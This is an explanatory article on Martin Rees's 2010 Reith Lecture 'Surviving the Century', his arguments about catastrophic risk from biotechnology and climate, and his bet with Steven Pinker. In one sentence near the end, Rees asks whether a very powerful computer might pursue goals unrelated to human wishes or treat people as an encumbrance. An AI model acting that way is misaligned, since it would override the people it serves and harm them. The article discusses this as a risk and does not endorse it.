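# Martin Rees's 2010 Reith Lecture "Surviving the Century"

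## The lecture and what it said

"Surviving the Century" is a lecture by the British cosmologist Martin Rees about the threats humanity faces in the twenty-first century and what science can do to meet them. Rees gave it in Cardiff on 13 May 2010, and BBC Radio 4 broadcast it on 8 June as the second of that year's four Reith Lectures. He spoke about climate change, clean energy, population, food, and the possibility of nuclear or biological terrorism.

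The BBC began the Reith Lectures in 1948 and named them after John Reith, its first director-general, who thought that broadcasting should enrich the intellectual and cultural life of the nation. Each year it invites a leading figure to give them. Bertrand Russell was the first, and J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had led the laboratory that built the atomic bomb, gave them in 1953. The choice of Rees was tied to events in 2010. He recalls in *Reflections on key books* that the Royal Society, Britain's academy of sciences, was turning 350 and that the BBC had made 2010 a "year of science".

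Rees was then president of the Royal Society, Astronomer Royal (an honorary title for a senior British astronomer) and Master of Trinity College, Cambridge. He also sat in the House of Lords, where he belonged to no party. According to Prospect's profile *Cosmic man* (February 2010), he had long been active in Pugwash, the peace movement that Bertrand Russell and the physicist Joseph Rotblat founded in response to nuclear weapons. Many listeners would have known him from *Our Final Century*, his 2003 book on the dangers of new technology, which gave civilisation a fifty-fifty chance of surviving the century.

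Rees called his series "Scientific Horizons". In the first lecture, "The Scientific Citizen" (1 June), he asked scientists to do more to help the public understand science and its effects, according to the Royal Society's *2010 Reith Lectures* (2010). "Surviving the Century" followed a week later. "What We'll Never Know" (15 June) dealt with the limits of scientific knowledge, and the Royal Society's notice also mentions the search for extraterrestrial life. Rees gave the last lecture, "The Runaway World" (22 June), at the Open University in Milton Keynes. He called for money for research and for education that would draw young people into science, according to the summary on Global Player's *The Runaway World* (2010). The Royal Society also lists among that lecture's themes a warning about "the dangers of unrestrained technology", which a listener might expect to find in "Surviving the Century".

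This account draws on the BBC's short summary of the episode, a report by a member of the Cardiff audience, and reviews of the book Rees made from the series, along with a few notices and blog posts from the time. It does not use the BBC's transcript. The sources are good evidence of his subjects and general position, but not of his exact words.

In April 2011, Profile Books published Rees's *From Here to Infinity* (2011), which has a chapter for each lecture, an introduction and a conclusion. In Matthews's *Questions and answers with Martin Rees* (2012), an interview for the magazine *Physics Today*, Rees explained that he had kept the structure of the lectures but more than doubled their length. He restored material he had cut from his first drafts to fit the time limit, and added more in response to feedback from radio listeners. He revised the text substantially again for the 2012 American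 edition. More than half of the book was therefore never broadcast. A sentence from the chapter "Surviving the Century" is good evidence of what Rees thought at about that time, but he may not have spoken it in Cardiff.

### Two meanings of survival

"Surviving" in the title can refer to dangers of very different sizes. A global catastrophic risk is the risk of an event that does severe harm across the world, whether or not humanity survives it. An existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects. A pandemic that killed a billion people and left the rest able to rebuild would be a global catastrophe, but not an existential one.

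Most of what Rees discussed in Cardiff falls under global catastrophic risk. Food shortages and a warming climate can kill enormous numbers of people without ending the species. In the Open University's *Surviving the 21st Century*, Stephen Serjeant's interview with him before the lectures, Rees thought it very unlikely that anything would wipe out humanity even in the next thousand years. He expected people to get through the next hundred, with possible setbacks if they handled scientific advances badly or failed to cope with a growing population and its demand for food and resources.

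He also set natural disasters aside as a threat to the species, since they are intrinsically no worse now than they were for the Neanderthals. But they now do more damage. An earthquake kills more people under a crowded city, and a modest volcanic eruption had caused disruption that spring because modern life depends on aircraft.

### What Rees covered

Rees discussed climate change first. According to the BBC's summary, which survives on the podcast directory Chartable as *Surviving the Century*, he argued that humanity is using up natural resources ever more quickly, and that carbon dioxide in the atmosphere will reach "truly threatening levels" unless the world cuts its emissions substantially. He said those cuts require international cooperation and global funding for clean technology, and that Britain should stay ahead of other countries in developing that technology and take the lead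 in wave and tidal energy.

A row over the conduct of climate researchers at the University of East Anglia was still fresh when Rees gave the lecture, and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change had made an error about the melting of Himalayan glaciers. Prospect had asked Rees about both in February. It paraphrased him as saying that they were embarrassing but did not change the main fact, which was that atmospheric carbon dioxide stood at its highest level for 500,000 years.

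The most detailed listener's account of Rees's remarks on energy is Farm Ideas' *Reith Lecture lacked bite* (2010), a blog post that the British farming magazine published on the day of the broadcast. It describes Rees as strongly in favour of wind and tidal power and "quite pro nuclear". The last description may be a little too simple. Three months before the Cardiff lecture, Rees told Prospect that he accepted a case for new reactors in Britain but was uneasy about nuclear power worldwide on a scale large enough to matter, because he doubted that the world could handle the waste or stop the spread of weapons.

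Rees also spent a good part of the hour on population and food. According to the Farm Ideas blogger, he worried about fast-growing populations and about the American way of life, which would do untold damage if the whole world adopted it. He proposed genetically modified crops as part of the answer on food. The blogger objected that Rees had praised them from a scientific standpoint but passed over the economics. A few large companies, the blogger warned, could end up supplying the seed, feed and fertiliser and marketing the harvest, with farmers unable to work outside their system. The blogger also found little that was new, having heard similar arguments from John Beddington, the government's chief scientist, and from the economist Nicholas Stern.

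Rees also spoke about deliberate harm. The astrophysicist Peter Coles, who was in the audience and blogs as telescoper, recalled in his post *A Reith Lecture* that Rees mentioned "the possibility of nuclear or bio-terrorism". Bioterror is the deliberate release of a harmful biological agent. Rees pairs it with bioerror, his word for an accident with the same effect. In the BBC's summary, the danger comes from "random elements including fanatics" who abuse new technologies. The Farm Ideas blogger instead heard a call to control fanatics who threaten scientists and their research. Rees may have made both points, or the blogger may have misheard, but the BBC's version fits better with Coles's memory and with what Rees was telling interviewers that year.

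The lecture probably spent little time on the misuse of technology compared with climate and energy. Only one of the eight sentences in the BBC's summary is about it. Welsh Icons' *Radio 4's Reith Lectures 2010 come to Cardiff* (2010) carried the advance announcement, which names population, food shortages, climate change and clean energy but not terrorism. Coles also listed climate and renewable energy before it. The one exception is a short blurb, probably from the podcast, which a blogger posted in Anne Is Man's *Reith Lectures 2010* (2010). It includes the question of whether we will "destroy ourselves through bio-error or bio-terror" and doesn't mention climate. But a three-sentence blurb is meant to attract listeners, and the more alarming subject does that better.

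Reviews of the book describe the chapter similarly. The Bassetti Foundation's *From Here to Infinity* (2011) lists topics from the Cuban missile crisis through population trends, biodiversity, climate and energy to the political and social challenges of the coming decades. The chapter clearly includes nuclear war, as a historical subject and one involving states. Rees's complaint that people worry about carcinogens in food but ignore unlikely, enormous disasters, such as a lethal pandemic, appears instead in the chapter for the first lecture.

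None of the summaries mentions artificial intelligence. They are too short to prove that Rees never brought it up, but it is very unlikely to have been a main theme. When he listed the new vulnerabilities that concerned him in a *Physics Today* interview two years later, he named failures cascading through electricity grids and financial networks, cyberattack, and synthetic biology in the hands of terrorists. He brought up intelligent machines separately, telling Matthews that some aspects of physical reality may lie beyond human brains and have to await a more intelligent species, "whether organic or silicon-based".

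### Able science, unwilling politics

Rees described the dangers in stark terms but still called himself an optimist, in the sense that he believed science could find solutions to the most pressing problems. Coles, who attended the lecture, sensed that Rees was closer to a pessimist about whether anyone would carry out those solutions, given the economic and political constraints. The BBC's announcement had already described Rees as a "techno-optimist" who saw reasons for pessimism.

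Rees states the position most clearly in the book's chapter "Surviving the Century", which the cosmologist Primack (2012) quotes in *From Here to Infinity*, a review for *Physics Today*. Rees saw "no scientific impediment to achieving a sustainable world beyond 2050", with developing countries having narrowed the gap with developed ones and everyone gaining from further technical advances. His pessimism came from politics and sociology, from "the gap between potentialities and what actually happens". Coles had heard much the same thing in May 2010, so the passage is a fair guide to the lecture's conclusion, whenever Rees wrote it.

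Rees told Prospect that politics can fail where science can succeed because people care more about their surroundings and kin than about strangers decades in the future, and because human brains evolved on the savannah, where no one had to plan fifty years ahead. Politicians face the same pull, so "the immediate trumps the important". Kirkus Reviews' notice of the book's American edition, *From Here to Infinity*, highlights his warning that long-term strategies lose to issues that a government can settle within one electoral cycle.

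Rees did not regard this short-sightedness as fixed. He told *Prospect* that the builders of Ely Cathedral thought the world would end quite soon and knew little of it beyond the fens, yet they built something that has lasted a thousand years. He found it shameful that people today, with longer horizons and far greater resources, were reluctant to think fifty years ahead. Chisholm (2010), in her *Spectator* radio review *The need to know*, reports that the cathedral also came up in the Reith series. She admired the lectures and wondered how many active scientists there were in Britain's new government, which had taken office two days before the Cardiff recording.

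The audience's reaction that night was an example of the problem. Wanting to sound positive about renewable energy, Rees mentioned a Severn Barrage, a proposed tidal power scheme across the estuary from Cardiff to Weston-super-Mare. Coles wrote twelve days later, in a post now in telescoper's *Archive for Severn Barrage*, that people shuffled uneasily in their seats and some asked tersely sceptical questions at the end. Many locals feared for the estuary's environment.

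The physics was on Rees's side. The power available to a turbine rises with the density of the fluid and with the cube of its speed:

P ≈ ½ ερAv³

Here ε is the turbine's efficiency, ρ the density of the fluid, A the area of the turbine and v the speed of the flow. Sea water is about 850 times as dense as air, so a turbine in a tidal stream yields about 850 times the power of one of the same size and efficiency in a wind of the same speed. To match the tide, the wind would have to blow nearly ten times as fast, which for the Severn means about 80 knots. Some barrage designs use the rise and fall of the water instead of the stream. Coles estimated that a barrage could produce 2 gigawatts on average and would probably cost more than £20 billion. He found the idea compelling if engineers could limit the damage to the estuary. A barrage would provide a large, predictable supply of clean power,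 but the people who lived beside the estuary were far from sure that they wanted it.

The reports differ in emphasis on how much science can solve. Kirkus reports Rees as insisting that there are no solutions outside science. Coles understood him to say that science is vital but not enough, and that people must also change the way they live. The two accounts are compatible, but Coles's is closer to the passage that Primack quotes.

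The Farm Ideas blogger's main complaint was that Rees called for research and international cooperation but gave no call to action and no targets. More research looks like an odd remedy if politics is the obstacle, though Rees could answer that cheap clean energy would let politicians cut emissions while asking voters for less sacrifice and foresight. That is a reasonable case for putting British money into new energy technology. It does less to address his worry about whether countries will cooperate at all, and the BBC's summary offers no way to get them to.

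The diagnosis also fits climate change much better than it fits bioterror. The remedies for climate change exist or are within reach, but too few governments act on them. In a biological attack, a handful of people can use science to do harm even if nearly everyone else behaves responsibly. Rees saw the difference. In the Open University interview he worried about "very small dissident groups or weirdoes empowered by the latest technology", a threat that electoral cycles don't explain.

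## The argument for catastrophic risk from technology

By the time of the Cardiff lecture, Rees had been warning about small groups with powerful technology for at least seven years, first making the case at length in *Our Final Century*. Rees (2014) recalls in *Martin Rees*, a talk printed in the New Statesman, that he had ended the title with a question mark but his publisher deleted it. The American publisher called the book *Our Final Hour* (2003). Two lectures followed. *Dark Material* (Rees, 2006) was given at the Hay literary festival in memory of Joseph Rotblat, the only scientist to leave the wartime atomic bomb project once Hitler no longer seemed likely to get a bomb first. *The Next Half-Century* (Rees, 2008) was the Ditchley Foundation's annual lecture, given to a mainly British and American audience.

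In *Our Fragile Future*, a Vision interview about the book, Rees explained that its fifty-fifty odds referred to a setback to civilisation as bad as a catastrophic nuclear war, not to extinction. The odds don't rest on biology alone. In the Rotblat lecture, he also worried about a nuclear standoff between new superpowers within a hundred years, and said that only an optimist would put the chance much below 50%.

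### From boilers to pathogens

Accidents with older technology had limited effects. When a steam boiler exploded, it killed the people nearby, but Rees told his Ditchley audience that there was an "upper bound" to how horrible that could be. He had used the same example in the Rotblat lecture, adding that some modern experiments could have global effects if they went wrong. He also told Vision that a small fraction of people have always wanted to cause mass destruction, but that in the past one person could do only limited damage.

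Networks and travel remove part of that limit. At Ditchley, Rees said that aircraft and crowded megacities help epidemics spread, and that people now depend heavily on electricity grids, air traffic control, the internet and just-in-time deliveries. The physicist Robert Park gave a recent example in *End of the world?* (2003), his review of the book for Issues in Science and Technology. That August, a fairly small fault in Ohio had blacked out the north-eastern United States and parts of Canada. It also put out the lights in Park's Maryland office, which was outside the failed grid.

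In his 2014 talk, Rees added that societies have become more brittle. He said English villages kept going after the Black Death killed half their people, while a modern society could break down once its hospitals were overwhelmed, even with well under 1% of its people dead. He probably overstated this, since Covid-19 overwhelmed hospitals in several countries and their societies held together.

Building a nuclear weapon takes large, special-purpose facilities that are hard to hide, but biological and cyber attacks do not, as Rees pointed out in the Rotblat lecture. Biotechnology is dual-use, meaning its equipment and knowledge can serve both beneficial and harmful ends, so an inspector cannot tell a dangerous laboratory from a useful one by looking at its machines. *Martin Rees and Steven Pinker* (2021), an essay Rees wrote with the Harvard cognitive scientist Steven Pinker, gives examples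 from research. In 2011 a Dutch group and an American one made the H5N1 influenza virus both more virulent and more transmissible. Supporters said the work would help vaccine makers stay ahead of natural mutations, while critics feared an escape or a theft. The US government stopped funding such experiments in 2014 and relaxed the ban in 2017. A year later a Canadian team reported that it had synthesised the extinct horsepox virus, which implied that someone could synthesise smallpox too. However, these were professional scientists in established laboratories, so their success is weak evidence of what an amateur could do.

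Rees expected the ability to cause mass harm to spread very widely. In *A planet on the brink of oblivion*, an essay for Times Higher Education, Rees (2003) imagined "millions of independent fingers on the button of a doomsday machine", where one irrational act or mistake could kill everyone. He suspected that such a situation was too unstable ever to arise, like a very high house of cards. But he thought that millions of people would be able to match the worst terrorist attacks of the day long before technology reached that extreme.

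In 2008 Rees again said that the techniques would be "accessible to millions", and quoted the US National Academy of Sciences in support. The Academy warned that "just a few individuals with specialised skills" could make lethal biological weapons cheaply and easily. This supports Rees on equipment and team size, but it doesn't show that millions of people will have the skills, which is the least secure step in his argument.

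If millions of people had the capability to misuse biotechnology, some of them would be dangerous. Rees thought people were wrong to expect a technical education to produce balanced minds. He cited the Raelians and Heaven's Gate, two cults whose followers claimed to be scientific, and he compared people who write computer viruses to arsonists. He did not expect the main threat to come from terrorist groups with definite political aims, since nobody can predict where a pathogen will spread. In 2014 he said his worst nightmare was an "eco-fanatic" with biological expertise who believes there are a few billion too many humans.

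Regulation would have to work everywhere to stop such a person. In 1975 leading molecular biologists met at Asilomar in California and agreed not to do certain gene-splicing experiments. Rees admired the precedent but doubted that scientists could repeat it, because the research community had become much larger and more commercial. He argued in both lectures that if one country acted alone, its most dynamic researchers and companies would move somewhere more permissive, as a few stem cell researchers already had. At Ditchley he added that the rules might be as hard to enforce as drug laws.

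Rees was not consistent about the belief that anything possible will be done somewhere, whatever the law says. In the Rotblat lecture he called this belief "exceedingly dangerous", whether or not it is true, because it leads to despair. Eight years later he asserted it himself: "Whatever can be done will be done by someone, somewhere." His earlier position was wiser, because rules that some people evade can still usefully reduce the number of attempts.

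### Expected loss

Rees's case for acting on unlikely disasters comes from insurance. Expected loss is the probability of an event multiplied by the harm it would do:

expected loss = probability × harm

At Ditchley, Rees applied this to pandemics. He said a global pandemic could kill tens of millions and cost many trillions of dollars, so measures against one deserved a higher priority. For illustration, if a pandemic costing $10 trillion has a 1% chance of happening in any given year, the expected loss is $100 billion a year. If governments together spent $5 billion a year on monitoring and vaccines, and this cut the risk by only a tenth, it would still reduce the expected loss by $10 billion a year.

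This works reasonably well for natural pandemics, which have happened often enough to give some idea of their frequency. It works better for asteroids. Rees said in 2014 that a body large enough to cause a global catastrophe hits Earth about once every ten million years, and calculated that reducing asteroid risk was worth a billion dollars a year.

Risk estimates are much less certain when people are the cause. In the same talk, Rees put the annual risk of thermonuclear destruction during the Cold War at about 10,000 times the risk from asteroids. If he meant the asteroid impacts expected about once every ten million years, that comes to one in a thousand a year, or about 4% over forty years. Yet he also quoted President Kennedy's odds for the Cuban missile crisis alone, which were between one in three and evens. These figures are hard to reconcile even though strategists have studied nuclear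 war for decades, and nobody has comparable experience of engineered pandemics.

Expected loss gives the strangest results when the harm is enormous and the probability minute. According to Park's review, Rees compared such cases in the book to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a small chance of an infinite reward should decide what a person does. The cases included the possibility that self-copying nanomachines might escape and turn the world into more of themselves ("grey goo") and that a particle collider might destroy the Earth. Rees conceded in the South China Morning Post's *Doomsday prophet places bet against odds* that the odds against a collider disaster were at least a billion to one. With about six billion people alive at the time, a one-in-a-billion chance of killing them all gives an expected loss of six lives. That seems tolerable for a major scientific project, but counting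 everyone who might have lived later could make the expected loss almost any size.

Park dismissed grey goo because bacteria are already tiny machines that turn their surroundings into copies of themselves, and they stop when the local food runs out. He also argued that a determined person can imagine a route to disaster from almost any experiment, and that slowing science leads to deaths too. If HIV had appeared ten years earlier, doctors could not have identified the infection before patients developed AIDS, and the epidemic would have been far worse.

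Park's objection is strong against the more exotic scenarios, where someone has to invent the probability before multiplying it by the loss. Rees invited this objection at Ditchley by saying that for some new risks "even a tiny probability is unacceptable". That rule is stricter than expected loss and would stop a great deal of research. He can't have meant it quite literally, since in the Rotblat lecture he had rejected a blanket ban on risky experiments because it would paralyse science and deny everyone the benefits.

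### A million people, and Pinker's objection

A made-up example helps to test the argument about individuals. Suppose that a million people are able to cause a biological disaster, and that each has a one in ten million chance of doing so in any year, through malice or by mistake. If they act independently, the chance of at least one disaster is

P = 1 − (1 − p)^(N × t)

where N is the number of capable people, p is each person's yearly chance and t is the number of years. The answer is 9.5% for one year and 86% for twenty. Nearly all of the million are harmless. On average only two of them would cause a disaster in those twenty years. To keep the twenty-year risk below 1%, each person's yearly chance would have to be less than about one in two billion.

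Pinker, who bet against Rees on this subject, disputes the number of people who pose this risk. In the 2021 essay, he argues that few people want senseless destruction, and only a fraction of those have the "knowledge, skill, intelligence and discipline to engineer a superbug". He adds that lone geniuses rarely achieve technological feats, and that complicated plots tend to collapse through mishaps, incompetence, defection or surveillance. The table keeps the yearly chance per person the same and varies how many of the million people actually have the skill and discipline.

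| Share with the skill and discipline | Capable people | Risk in one year | Risk over 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,000,000 | 9.5% | 86% |
| One in ten | 100,000 | 1.0% | 18% |
| One in a hundred | 10,000 | 0.1% | 2% |

If Pinker is right that only one in a hundred would qualify, a disaster that looked almost inevitable becomes unlikely. The six steps of Rees's argument don't rule this out. He shows why the number of capable people might grow, but doesn't estimate how large it is.

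The share of people with the necessary skill may grow, though. The project that produced the first draft of the human genome cost $3 billion, and twenty years later sequencing a genome cost less than $1,000. Biohacking has become a hobby. If better tools raised the skilled share from one in a hundred to one in ten, the twenty-year risk would rise from 2% to 18%. Cheap sequencing doesn't give anyone the practical skill to make a weapon, so it takes experiments, such as the later trials of AI help in biology, to find out how fast the share is rising.

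Pinker's point about motive also does not rule out bioerror, which is less frightening than Rees's lone fanatic but harder for Pinker to answer. Many hundreds of laboratories study or modify dangerous pathogens, and their staff already have the skill and need no motive to make a mistake. A leak from the Pirbright laboratory in Surrey caused a serious outbreak of foot-and-mouth disease in 2007.

Rees instead replies that even one success is too many if the damage cascades around the world. For example, a 2% chance over twenty years of an event that kills ten million people amounts to 200,000 expected deaths, or 10,000 a year. Many government safety programmes address smaller expected losses. Pinker's objection is therefore a good reason to doubt that a disaster will happen by a particular date, but a much weaker reason to neglect the danger.

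But this reply assumes that the successful attack is global. The pathogens that a loner could most easily make might spread badly or not at all. Rees himself predicted in 2003 that ordinary people would be able to match the worst terrorist attacks long before anyone had a doomsday machine. The worst attack of that period killed about 3,000 people, and another on that scale would be terrible but not a global catastrophe. Rees's full conclusion requires the technology to be both widely available and capable of worldwide harm, and he argues for the two separately.

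### Security, privacy and the duty of scientists

If the danger comes from individuals, governments will want to watch them. Campbell (2003), reviewing *Our Final Century*, took Rees's main suggestion to be that people may have to accept far more intrusive surveillance, and thought he seemed ready to contemplate it. The Independent's reviewer (*Our Final Century by Martin Rees*) read him the same way and was disappointed to find few remedies besides narrowing the gap between rich and poor. Rees did tell Vision that he hoped society would evolve so that fewer people were disaffected.

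Surveillance would have to prevent nearly all disasters to make the risk small. In the example of a million capable people, stopping half of all disasters lowers the twenty-year risk only from 86% to 63%. Lowering it to 2% would require stopping 99 in every 100. Rees admitted in the Rotblat lecture that even very intrusive surveillance would hardly eliminate the risk.

The political scientist Francis Fukuyama had warned that mood-altering drugs would reduce human variety and leave people passive. Rees said he had the opposite fear, because human variety includes a destructive fringe whose power keeps growing. He asked whether civilisation could protect itself without sacrificing diversity and individualism. He asked again at Ditchley and still had no answer, but he remarked that young people's carelessness with their details on Facebook and the general acceptance of CCTV suggested that people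 would put up surprisingly little resistance to losing their privacy.

Openness in science raises the same problem. Researchers normally publish their methods so that others can check and use them, but a recipe for a more transmissible virus is also useful to an attacker. The H5N1 researchers came under pressure to remove details from their papers. Some scientists said the horsepox team should not have published its findings even if the experiment was justified.

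Rees placed part of the responsibility on scientists. In both lectures he compared them to parents, who usually can't control what their grown children do but are lacking something if they don't care. He said scientists should likewise care what becomes of their ideas. They should forgo dangerous or unethical experiments, encourage good uses of their work, campaign against threatening ones and warn the public about hazards. His models were Rotblat and the other bomb scientists who returned to university life and spent decades trying to control what they had helped to make. Rotblat had favoured a Hippocratic oath for scientists. Rees was unsure whether an oath would have any substance, but agreed that scientists had this responsibility.

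This duty is limited, partly because researchers rarely know what their work will lead to. Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of his day, dismissed nuclear energy as "moonshine" in the 1930s, and the inventors of the laser did not foresee eye surgery. Rees also did not want scientists to decide alone how society applies their work. At Ditchley he said that they had joined the British debate on genetically modified crops too late, after campaigners and companies had polarised opinion. He said they had done better with nanotechnology by raising the issues early. A sense of duty won't restrain a fanatic, but it could make accidents rarer and keep some dangerous methods out of a fanatic's hands.

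### The long view

Rees, an astronomer, also considers the argument on the timescale of the Sun's life. The Sun is less than halfway through its life and has about six billion years left. He says most people accept that evolution took billions of years to produce humans but still think of humans as its end point. Rees expects any creatures that watch the Sun die to be as different from people as people are from bacteria. He told Prospect that future evolution could be as dramatic as past evolution.

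In both lectures, Rees asked his audience to imagine aliens who had watched the Earth for its whole history. For nearly all of those 4.5 billion years, they would have seen only slow change. Farming then altered the vegetation within a few thousand years. In the last fifty years, carbon dioxide rose unusually fast, the planet began to emit intense radio waves, and small objects left its surface for the Moon and other planets. The aliens could predict the death of the Sun, but Rees doubted that they could have predicted these sudden changes or could say what would follow.

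Rees concludes that this is the first century in which one species holds the planet's future in its hands. By his own account, the nuclear age had already given humans the power to threaten it, so his date is a few decades late. The error is minor given that, as he notes, the Earth is 45 million centuries old.

The possible harm is much larger when the distant future is counted. *Our Final Hour* compares humans to the first animals that crawled onto land, more than three hundred million years ago. They may have been "unprepossessing brutes", but killing them would have jeopardized the evolution of land animals. Human extinction could likewise prevent whatever might come after humans. Humanity's fate would matter little in a universe full of life, but the loss would be greater still if there is no life elsewhere. The Independent's reviewer noted that nobody knows whether there is.

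This reasoning applies to existential risk, but most of Rees's argument is about catastrophes that would leave survivors to rebuild, and the far future might then turn out much the same. For the reasoning to apply, a catastrophe would have to permanently damage humanity's prospects. In his 2003 essay, Rees comes closest to describing one when he suggests that repeated attacks nobody could prevent might make society corrode and regress, but he doesn't explain why it would never recover. Protecting people already alive is reason enough to improve laboratory safety and pandemic planning, even if a catastrophe would do no permanent damage.

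Intelligent machines played a small part in Rees's argument. His 2003 book listed superintelligent computers among the hazards, along with engineered pathogens and runaway nanomachines, but reviewers agreed that biology alarmed him most. At Ditchley he gave machines a single sentence, asking his audience to keep an open mind about robots with human attributes and computers that make discoveries worthy of a Nobel prize. He described these as surprises the next fifty years might bring, not as threats. He said more in 2014, when he asked whether a very powerful computer might pursue goals unrelated to human wishes or treat people as an encumbrance. According to Campbell, Rees had offered only a dubious comfort in the 2003 book: if the nearer dangers came to pass, technology would never advance far enough for supercomputers to take over.

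## Rees's forecasts and the bet with Steven Pinker

In February 2010, three months before he spoke in Cardiff, Rees still stood by the fifty-fifty odds in his 2003 book, according to Prospect. This is his best-known forecast, but people have repeated it in three versions that differ greatly in how bad the outcome would have to be.

The most alarming version of Rees's forecast is about extinction. In its description of the book, *Will the Human Race Survive the Twenty-First Century?*, the bookseller QBD says Rees suggests that "our species" has only a 50/50 chance. The book's subtitle, which refers to a "50/50 threat to humanity's survival", encouraged that reading. In *A darker future for our pale blue dot*, a review for Times Higher Education, the former British diplomat Tickell (2003) thought the publishers wanted to frighten readers. But in the sentence Tickell quotes from the book, Rees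 gave "our present civilisation on earth", rather than the species, no better than even odds of lasting until 2100. Primack reports a third version, a 50% chance of getting through the century without a disastrous setback.

Rees explained his forecast most clearly in his interview with Vision, where he spoke of a setback as bad as a nuclear war. When the interviewer called his odds of survival horrendous, he replied that he meant the survival of civilisation and thought it "unlikely that everyone is going to be wiped out". His forecast is therefore about a global catastrophic risk rather than human extinction. Primack's version is also fair if "disastrous" means about as bad as a nuclear war.

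Rees doesn't seem to have calculated the figure by adding up separate risks. He told Vision that his 50-50 odds showed he was "very open-minded" about whether the next hundred years would bring improvement or catastrophe, which sounds like an admission of uncertainty. Primack adds that many of Rees's colleagues surprised him by thinking a catastrophe even more likely. So his view was not eccentric, but neither he nor they had a record of past collapses from which to calculate the odds. Tickell was more optimistic. He had more faith in human ingenuity, and he recalled how many earlier prophets of doom had been wrong.

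### What 23 years can test

Nothing as bad as a nuclear war has happened since 2003. That sounds like good news for Rees's critics, but it counts for very little. If every year carries the same risk, and the risk over a century is R, then the chance of getting through t years without the event is

S = (1 − R)^(t/100)

If R is 50%, the risk is about 0.7% a year, which gives an 85% chance of no such event in 23 years. If R is 5%, that chance is about 99%. Both Rees and someone who thought the danger was a tenth as large should have expected the world to get through those 23 years without one.

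Suppose that in 2003 a reader thought the 5% and 50% figures equally likely to be right. After 23 years without a catastrophe, that reader should give the 5% figure a probability of 54%. Even a whole century without one would be weak evidence, raising that probability only to 66%, because the chance of that outcome is one in two even if the 50% figure is right.

The assumption that the risk is spread evenly doesn't fit Rees's argument very well. He expected more people to gain dangerous abilities as technology advanced, so most of the risk should come later. He also told Vision that the chance of an exchange of tens of thousands of nuclear weapons had fallen for the time being, but that a standoff as serious as the Cold War could return. The table compares an evenly spread risk with one that starts at zero in 2003 and rises steadily for a hundred years.

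| Risk over the century | No event in 23 years, even risk | No event in 23 years, rising risk |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 85% | 96% |
| 5% | 99% | 99.7% |

If the risk is rising, the years since 2003 tell us almost nothing about which figure is better.

All this assumes that Covid-19 was not the setback Rees had in mind, though it was certainly a global catastrophe. The World Health Organization received reports of more than 7 million deaths by May 2023 but thinks that at least 20 million people died, according to its *Independent assessment of the origins of SARS-CoV-2* (2025), which puts the economic losses at $11 trillion to $16 trillion or more. Tickell's review now looks perceptive for wanting Rees to say more about natural hazards such as new diseases. One of his two examples was Sars, whose virus is a close relative of the one that causes Covid-19.

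Whether Covid-19 counts as a setback matters because a setback that has happened is much stronger evidence about the risk than the absence of one. If the risk is spread evenly over time, a setback within 23 years is about thirteen times as likely at a risk of 50% a century as at 5%. Counting Covid-19 would therefore make Rees look prescient.

Covid-19 shouldn't count as the kind of setback Rees forecast. Its twenty million deaths were about one person in 400, and a catastrophic nuclear war would kill a far larger share and destroy cities as well. A threshold low enough to include Covid-19 would also include the 1918 influenza pandemic and both world wars. The twentieth century would then have had at least three such setbacks, so a 50% chance of one in the twenty-first would be optimistic.

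### The bet

Rees also made a forecast that seemed much easier to test. He posted it on Long Bets, a website that the Long Now Foundation started in 2002 to make forecasters more accountable. The foundation is an American organisation that promotes long-term thinking. Under the site's rules (Long Now Foundation, 2020), anyone can post a prediction with an argument, a sum of money and an end date at least two years away. The prediction becomes a bet when a challenger posts a counterargument and the two agree on a stake. The foundation judges the result and gives the money to the winner's chosen charity.

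Rees predicted that bioterror or bioerror would cause "one million casualties in a single event" within a six-month period starting by the end of 2020. Casualties would ideally include people who needed hospital treatment, so the event did not have to kill a million people. Deaths the pathogen caused only indirectly would not count. In support, he argued that by 2020 thousands or even millions of people would be able to cause a biological catastrophe.

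Pinker, who had written two books on the long decline of violence, poverty, illiteracy and disease, took the bet in 2017 for a stake of $400. In their joint essay, Rees and Pinker write that Rees "fervently hoped to lose" it. We can't tell from the bet what probability either man gave to the disaster. An even bet makes financial sense for Rees only if he thought the disaster more likely than not, but the money was going to charity and he may mainly have wanted to publicise the danger.

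Pinker argued that people tend to think an event probable if they can easily imagine it, and that they reward pessimism, since "pessimists are seen as serious and responsible, optimists as complacent and naive". He thought these biases helped explain many failed predictions, including those of nuclear war between the United States and the Soviet Union, mass starvation from overpopulation, wars over resources, weekly terrorist attacks on the scale of 11 September, and the collapse of computer systems at the start of 2000.

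These are good reasons to be suspicious of a frightening forecast, but they don't show how likely it is to come true. Nuclear war is also a weak example, because a danger that passes may still have been real, as Kennedy's odds for the Cuban missile crisis suggest. Rees could point to a bias in the other direction, because he thought decades of steady progress could make people overconfident.

Pinker's argument from base rates is stronger. A base rate is how often something has happened in the past, and Pinker held that an extreme and specific kind of event that has never happened is unlikely. He could find only two successful bioterror attacks. The Rajneeshee cult made 751 people ill in Oregon in 1984 but killed nobody, and the anthrax letters of 2001 killed five Americans. An accidental release of anthrax from a Soviet weapons plant had killed 66 people. Rees was predicting an event more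 than a thousand times as large as the Oregon attack, and after 2017 it had less than four years left to begin.

The lack of a million-casualty event between the Asilomar meeting of 1975 and 2017 made Pinker a strong favourite, but it could not show that the danger was negligible. If the risk had been 2% a year, there would still have been a 43% chance of no such event in that period, and Rees would have had about an 8% chance of winning over the four years of the bet.

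Rees answered that rare, extreme events account for most of the risk, much as one crash can wipe out years of gains in a financial market. Pinker agreed in part, accepting that wars and pandemics have a "thick tail", meaning that very large ones are unlikely but not astronomically so. The worst event so far is therefore a poor guide to the worst still to come. This supports Rees's general case more than his bet, since a thick tail does not make an extreme event likely in any particular four years. Pinker also doubted that many people had both the wish and the skill to cause such a disaster.

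### Settling it

Covid-19 then met every condition of the bet except, perhaps, the cause. Matt Ridley, a science writer and friend of both men, reported in the Spectator on 7 December 2024 that there were half a million confirmed deaths by the end of June 2020 and another 1.4 million by December, so the second half of the year alone met the bet's threshold. But Rees had worded the bet to exclude natural pandemics, and Pinker would not have taken it otherwise. The result therefore depended on whether the virus had come from an animal or from a laboratory accident.

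In 2020, the Long Now Foundation initially concluded that the predicted event had not happened. It dismissed the idea that the virus was a bioterror attack on China as a conspiracy theory. It did not mention a laboratory accident, although the bet also covered bioerror.

Rees and Pinker discussed the result by email in the first week of January 2021. Most experts then thought that the virus had jumped from animals to people, which would have made Pinker the winner, as Rees had hoped. But neither man felt he could dismiss the possibility that an altered coronavirus had leaked from the Wuhan Institute of Virology, so they agreed at once to wait for clearer evidence.

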